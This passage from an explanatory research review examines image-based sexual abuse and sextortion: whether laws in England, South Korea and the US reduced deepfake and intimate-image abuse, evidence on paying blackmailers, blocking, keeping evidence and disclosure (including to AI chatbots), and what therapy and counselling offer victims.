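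Calls for help did not fall after the change. The Revenge Porn Helpline received nearly 25,000 reports in 2025, up 11% on 2024, and those two years account for more than half of the 85,000 reports since 2015. The rise could mean that there is more abuse, or that more people know the helpline exists or know that sharing intimate images without consent is a crime.

South Korea raised its penalties in autumn 2024, after the discovery of the Telegram deepfake rooms. Deepfake cases recorded by police were already rising, from 180 in all of 2023 to 297 in the first seven months of 2024. Police identified about 52 suspects a month between January and November 2024, and made about 120 arrests a month over the following year.

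Police made more than twice as many arrests a month, but that does not show whether the penalties deter anyone. The new law made it a crime just to watch the fakes, the scandal encouraged victims to come forward, and police ran a special crackdown that year. Any of these would raise arrests even if fewer fakes were being made. A repeated survey asking young South Koreans whether someone had made a fake of them would be a much better test.

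### Did the US law reduce the abuse?

The most careful study so far found no reduction. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three websites from November 2024 to September 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and the best-known site for sexual deepfakes shut down a week later, so they treated the two events as one shock. For each website section devoted to fakes, they forecast activity after the shock from other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before it, then compared the forecast with what happened.

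| Section | Weekly difference from the forecast | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | yes |
| Site A, deepfakes: new contributors | +111 | yes |
| Site B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | yes |
| Site B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11 | yes |
| Site B, fakes: posts | +17 | no |
| Site B, celebrities: posts | -65 | no |
| Anonymous message board, requests: posts | +3,294 | uncertain |

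The result for the message board is uncertain because there were only nine other sections to compare it with. With so few, even the most extreme result possible would arise by chance one time in ten. The whole board had also been offline for 11 days in April. The board still deserves attention because its users often target private people. Of 1,000 opening posts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, most often of someone such as a girlfriend, a colleague or a classmate.

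The study does not show that the law increased the abuse. Some of the growth must have come from users moving over from the closed site. Image generators also improved in 2025, which would have made sections for AI images grow faster than other pornography with or without a law. On Site A the rise began in March, before the vote. The study is good evidence only that the threat of prosecution did not cause a large, immediate fall on these websites. It ended before the removal duty took effect and before the first conviction, so it provides no evidence about the effects of either.

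### Do victims fare better?

Victims who report images most often want them removed, so quick removal is a benefit in itself. Whether it also reduces depression or fear is unknown. Simply comparing victims whose images came down with those whose images stayed up would mislead, because images that stay up have usually spread further. Researchers could learn more from the American deadline by giving the same questionnaire to victims who reported images in the months before and after 19 May 2026, to see whether those with faster removals recovered sooner.

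Reporting to the police is less popular. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, a 2026 pilot study, cites an experiment in which volunteers who tried to report non-consensual pornography ran into obstacles. In England, police chiefs accept that some victims lack the confidence to come forward. The NPCC promises changes in how forces investigate in *Police work with the Revenge Porn Helpline to combat intimate image abuse*, but this does not show that victims get a better response.

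Even a successful prosecution can take a long time. In the Ohio case, according to Beck, about 20 months passed between a woman's first complaint to police and the man's prison sentence. She had gone to her local police about anonymous messages containing real and fake images of her. Officers questioned the man two days later, and he admitted sending them. They arrested him on a minor charge, and he was ordered not to contact her. Three months later, one of her colleagues began to receive the images. Police warned him again, but the messages continued.

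In that case, police could at least find the suspect. When the offender is a stranger abroad, a victim may give a statement, hand over a phone containing intimate pictures and never hear of an arrest. No study in this field appears to have compared the later mental health of victims who went to the police with that of similar victims who didn't, so we don't know whether reporting helps or harms victims on average.

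### Children as offenders

Laws against sexual images of children can also apply to children who take such images of themselves. A girl who wants to report a boy for forwarding her picture may therefore fear getting into trouble with the police for taking it.

Since 2016, police in England and Wales have been able to record the offence and close the case without charge when a child has shared a sexual image and prosecution would not be in the public interest. They may still disclose the record in some background checks for jobs. NCMEC's service avoids this problem because a teenager can submit a hash without giving a name.

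Deciding what to do with children who abuse others is harder. The youngest suspects in South Korea's deepfake cases, aged 10 to 13, are too young for criminal punishment, though a court can order counselling or send them to a juvenile facility. A seven-year maximum sentence is unlikely to deter a 12-year-old who does not know about it. The threat of such a sentence may also discourage reporting, because a victim who wants a classmate to delete a picture may not want to send him to court, and teachers may hesitate for the same reason.

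## What helps a victim recover?

Most victims of sextortion are told to stop replying, keep the evidence, tell someone they trust and not pay. Some data support the advice not to pay, and the rest comes mainly from practitioners' experience. Trauma-focused therapy helps victims of other sexual abuse and probably helps many victims of image-based abuse. But some victims of image-based abuse are still in danger when they ask for help, and the standard treatments don't assume ongoing danger.

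### The first hours of an extortion

Thorn and NCMEC advise victims not to pay, to report the blackmail to NCMEC and to the platform, and to block the offender. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) advises parents to help their child save messages, usernames and other details, without sharing any harmful images. If the victim is thinking about suicide, getting help with that comes first. Americans can text THORN to 741741 at any hour to reach a crisis counsellor.

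In the CyberTipline reports, some blackmailers threatened to release the images if the child left a video call or took too long to answer. In 38% of the reports that included chat logs, blackmailers exaggerated what would happen if the images came out, often by claiming that the victim's life would be ruined. Thorn and NCMEC warn that such claims are harder to resist when a child has heard something similar at home, for example from a parent who said that a leaked nude would ruin a boy's future.

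### Does paying end it?

Besides the CyberTipline analysis, at least two other sources cover how often the blackmail continued after a victim gave in. Thorn and NCMEC cite the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's count of Reddit posts, and Wolbers and colleagues cite an older Thorn survey of 2,097 victims.

| Data | What victims did | Demands or threats continued |
|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline reports, 2020 to 2023 | paid | 27% |
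| Reddit posts about sextortion | paid | 93% |
| Thorn's 2017 survey | complied with any demand | 64% |

The first figure is probably too low. A boy who paid an hour before he reports may not have received the next demand yet. Many reports are only a few sentences long, and just 8.9% mention any effect on the victim. The Reddit figure is probably too high, because victims whose blackmailer vanished after a payment have less reason to post. The 64% figure comes from a survey in which few victims faced demands for money, so it mostly describes victims who sent more images or stayed in a relationship.

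All three support the claim that giving in often fails, but none shows that refusing works better, because none compares victims who gave in with victims who refused. Edwards and Hollely (2023), in *Online sextortion*, analysed 23,705 reports that victims had sent to Scam Survivors, an online support forum. The form had a question about how much money the offender wanted but none about whether the victim had paid, so these reports cannot show whether refusing works better either.

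The amounts involved are another reason not to pay. In the CyberTipline reports, the median demand was $390 and the median payment was $100. Offenders seem to ask for a lot and take whatever they can get, so paying does not settle the demand. Victims who have already paid therefore have as much reason to refuse as those who haven't.

Researchers could run a better test by asking victims a month later whether they paid, whether the demands continued and whether anyone released the images. They would have to compare victims of similar offenders, because victims who face the most aggressive threats may be the most likely to pay.

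### Blocking the offender and keeping evidence

In Thorn's sextortion survey, 44% of the 285 victims blocked the offender. Thorn did not publish whether offenders carried out their threats less often against victims who blocked them. The argument for blocking is that a stranger who wants money has little to gain from a victim who stops replying, and can move on to another.

The CyberTipline reports, like Thorn's survey, suggest that offenders usually do not release the images. In 1,837 reports, the offender had threatened to post images on a named platform, and in 102 of those (about 6%) the victim said images had been shared. This is a minimum, since many victims reported too early to know whether images had been shared. In many of the cases where images were shared, they went privately to a limited number of people.

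Blocking protects a victim less when the offender is a former boyfriend or a classmate, who knows where the victim lives and can reach friends in person. These offenders carry out their threats much more often than strangers do. Blocking may still be right, but the victim also needs a plan for school and for getting home safely, which advice written for victims of foreign gangs will not include.

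Keeping evidence is practical advice, since police and platforms need an account name or a payment record to find the offender. In Thorn's survey, 22% of victims deleted the app and 18% closed their account. Either step may destroy the messages, so it makes sense to save them first.

### Whom do victims tell?

Most victims tell someone, often a friend. Cubitt and colleagues report that in the 2021 Australian Child Maltreatment Study, 64.3% of young people who had experienced non-consensual sharing of sexual images told someone, and about half of those told a friend first. In their own 2026 survey, which also counted sexual requests from adults, 65.7% of victims told someone.

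Disclosure rates vary widely in other studies. *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* covers about 2,000 victims, of whom 46% told friends, 21% told their mothers and 3% told the police. *Why They Speak Up (or Don’t)*, a study of adolescents groomed online by adults, found that 73% told a peer and 55% told an adult. Some said their friends understood such things better and made less fuss.

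| Study | Experience | Told nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Child Maltreatment Study, 2021 | non-consensual sharing | 36% |
| Cubitt and colleagues, 2026 | non-consensual sharing or sexual requests from adults | 34% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | any online sexual interaction | about 20% |
| *Technology mediation in child sexual exploitation and abuse in Africa and Asia* | sexual exploitation or abuse involving technology | 51% |
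| *Why They Speak Up (or Don’t)* | online grooming | 14% |

Thorn's figure is the hardest to interpret, partly because its 2025 survey of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 included interactions that the young person welcomed. Thorn also seems to count blocking or reporting someone as telling, but 87% of those affected had used online tools, which would leave at most 13% who told nobody. The finding that only 46% sought help offline is clearer.

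The Australian results for boys and girls also probably have their labels swapped. Cubitt and colleagues report that boys more often told friends (76.6% against 44.8% of girls) and girls more often told parents. But they also report that 65.7% of all 188 who told someone told friends, and 128 of the 188 were girls. If only 44.8% of the girls had told friends, the total would be about 55%. Swapping the two groups' figures gives about 67%, which is close to the reported total.

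Some victims stay silent because they do not yet see what happened to them as abuse. In *Understanding the prolonged impact of online sexual abuse occurring in childhood*, six of the eight people interviewed said that how they understood the experience had affected whether they could talk about it, and they came to that understanding only when they were much older. Others learned from friends or family that their pictures were online, so they never got to choose whom to tell.

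### Telling a chatbot

Among the Australian victims who told anyone, 18.7% told an AI chatbot and 13.2% told an authority, such as a teacher, doctor, counsellor, the police or a helpline. That is about 35 and 25 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Boys told a chatbot more often than girls did (27.1% against 14.6%). In Thorn's 2025 survey, 15% of young people who had had an online sexual interaction asked an AI tool for advice.

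It is unclear whether chatbots are replacing the people victims would otherwise have told. Cubitt and colleagues found that only 18.9% of those who told a chatbot also told a person, which would mean that about 28 of the 288 victims told only a chatbot and about 44% told no human. But the report gives the share who told no human as 35.4% in its results and "more than two-in-five" in its conclusion. If 35.4% is right, about as many victims confided in a person as in 2021. If 44% is right, fewer did, and a chatbot may have taken the place of a friend or parent for some victims.

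A frightened teenager can use a chatbot at three in the morning, and it won't tell the school. But it cannot sit with a boy who is thinking about suicide or go with him to the police. Its value also depends largely on its answers, which researchers could easily test by posing as a 15-year-old facing blackmail. They could record how often each chatbot advises against paying, suggests saving the messages, asks about suicidal thoughts and gives a helpline number.

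### Does telling someone help?

When a child tells an adult, the adult can contact the platform, speak to the school and stay with the child through the worst night. It is much harder to establish whether telling someone also improves mental health later, because victims who tell may be more distressed than those who don't, or have kinder parents.

How people react when a victim tells them about the abuse probably matters more than the telling itself. The psychologist Sarah Ullman and others have surveyed women who had been sexually assaulted and found more post-traumatic stress among those who were blamed or disbelieved. Supportive reactions usually have a weaker link to post-traumatic stress. Most of these surveys are cross-sectional, so a woman's distress may also affect how people treat her or how she remembers their reactions. Still, the finding fits what victims of image-based abuse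 describe, and the abuse may contribute to suicide partly through shame.

Young people have reason to expect blame. Thorn gives two figures from its 2025 survey for the share of minors who blame the victim when a nude leaks, 22% and one in three. Fear of shame and judgement also became a more common reason for not seeking help. *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* links victims' different reasons for keeping quiet to features of both the incident and the person, so one reassuring message is unlikely to reach everyone.

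The usual reassurance is that the victim did nothing wrong. *Sextortion*, a public advice page in Scotland, tells victims that they are not at fault, even if they first shared the image willingly. That is true and easy to say. Researchers could test its effect by training staff at randomly chosen schools to respond calmly to these cases, then comparing schools on how many pupils come forward and how they are doing months later.

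### What therapy can offer

None of the 12 studies that Wolbers and colleagues reviewed tested a treatment, but they had searched for research on harm, not therapy. The strongest evidence on treatment comes from trials with victims of in-person sexual abuse.

The best-studied treatment for children is trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapist explains common reactions to abuse and teaches the child ways to calm down. The child then gradually describes what happened, and the therapist helps correct beliefs such as "it was my fault". A parent usually takes part. In a 2004 American trial led by the psychiatrist Judith Cohen, 229 sexually abused children aged 8 to 14 received either this treatment or a supportive therapy in which the child and parent chose what to discuss. The trauma-focused group improved more on post-traumatic stress, depression, behaviour and shame.

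Similar methods work for adults. In 2002, Patricia Resick and her colleagues randomly assigned 171 women who had been raped to one of two trauma-focused therapies or to a waiting list. Both therapies greatly reduced post-traumatic stress and depression. The therapy that focused on changing beliefs about the rape also did better on some measures of guilt.

The work on guilt and shame seems most likely to transfer to victims of image-based abuse, because they blame themselves for similar reasons. Other parts may transfer less well, mainly because the threat may be continuing. Talking through a memory helps partly because the patient learns that the danger is over and the memory itself can do no harm. A girl whose classmates still have her picture has good reason to feel unsafe. A therapist who treated her fear as a symptom would be wrong and might lose her trust. She may need help removing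 the images and stopping the people who have them before any work on the memory.

Therapists can help victims judge the risk that their images will be released. A man who paid a stranger who blackmailed him from abroad two years ago, and has heard nothing since, may still check his messages in dread every morning. A therapist can help him see that release has become unlikely without telling him that it cannot happen.

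Some victims also have no memory of the abuse to work through. A woman whose flatmate secretly filmed her, or a boy whose classmate made a fake nude of him, did not know about it at the time. For them, the frightening events are finding out and what other people did next.

In Cohen's trial, 89% of the children had full post-traumatic stress disorder, which many victims of image-based abuse do not develop. Someone who is badly shaken for two weeks may need practical help and a patient friend more than a course of treatment.

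### Helplines and funded counselling

Helplines can reach people who would not ask for therapy. *Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service* (Schwab-Reese, Kanuri and Cash, 2019) analysed 244 conversations in which young people told an American text line about abuse or neglect of any kind. All 244 led the service to make a legally required report. A text line can therefore bring hidden abuse to the authorities, but a teenager who wants to keep it secret may be alarmed to learn that the counsellor must report it. The study examined what people wrote, so it cannot show whether they were better off afterwards.

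In October 2026 the online safety organisation Netsafe began a pilot in New Zealand that pays for up to three counselling sessions for people who report serious online harm. According to Xinhua's *8 pct of New Zealanders experience sextortion* (2026), counsellors from the network of Ignite Aotearoa, a wellbeing company, provide the sessions. Netsafe's research found that 8% of New Zealanders had experienced sextortion, and that 35% of these victims, equivalent to nearly 3% of the population, reported a moderate to severe effect on their mental wellbeing.

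Three sessions are enough to calm someone, plan the next steps and identify patients who need more treatment. A typical course of trauma-focused therapy has about a dozen sessions, so trials of that therapy do not show that three would work for someone with post-traumatic stress disorder. The pilot may be most useful for finding those people early and referring them on.

Asking clients whether they feel better after the third session would not show whether the sessions helped, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would improve without it. If Netsafe has more applicants than places, it could test this by using a lottery to decide who starts now and who starts in two months, with urgent cases exempt. Or it could randomly offer some clients three sessions and others ten.

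All participants should complete the same questionnaires on post-traumatic stress, depression and suicidal thoughts at the start, after the counselling sessions and six months later. The evaluators should also record whether threats were still arriving, whether the images had spread, whether the client paid or sent anything more, and who dropped out. They could then tell whether counselling helps more after the abuse has ended than while it continues.

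A trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Netsafe receives more than 2,000 reports of online harm a month. If one in 20 of those reports led to a suitable volunteer, Netsafe would recruit enough people in about four months.
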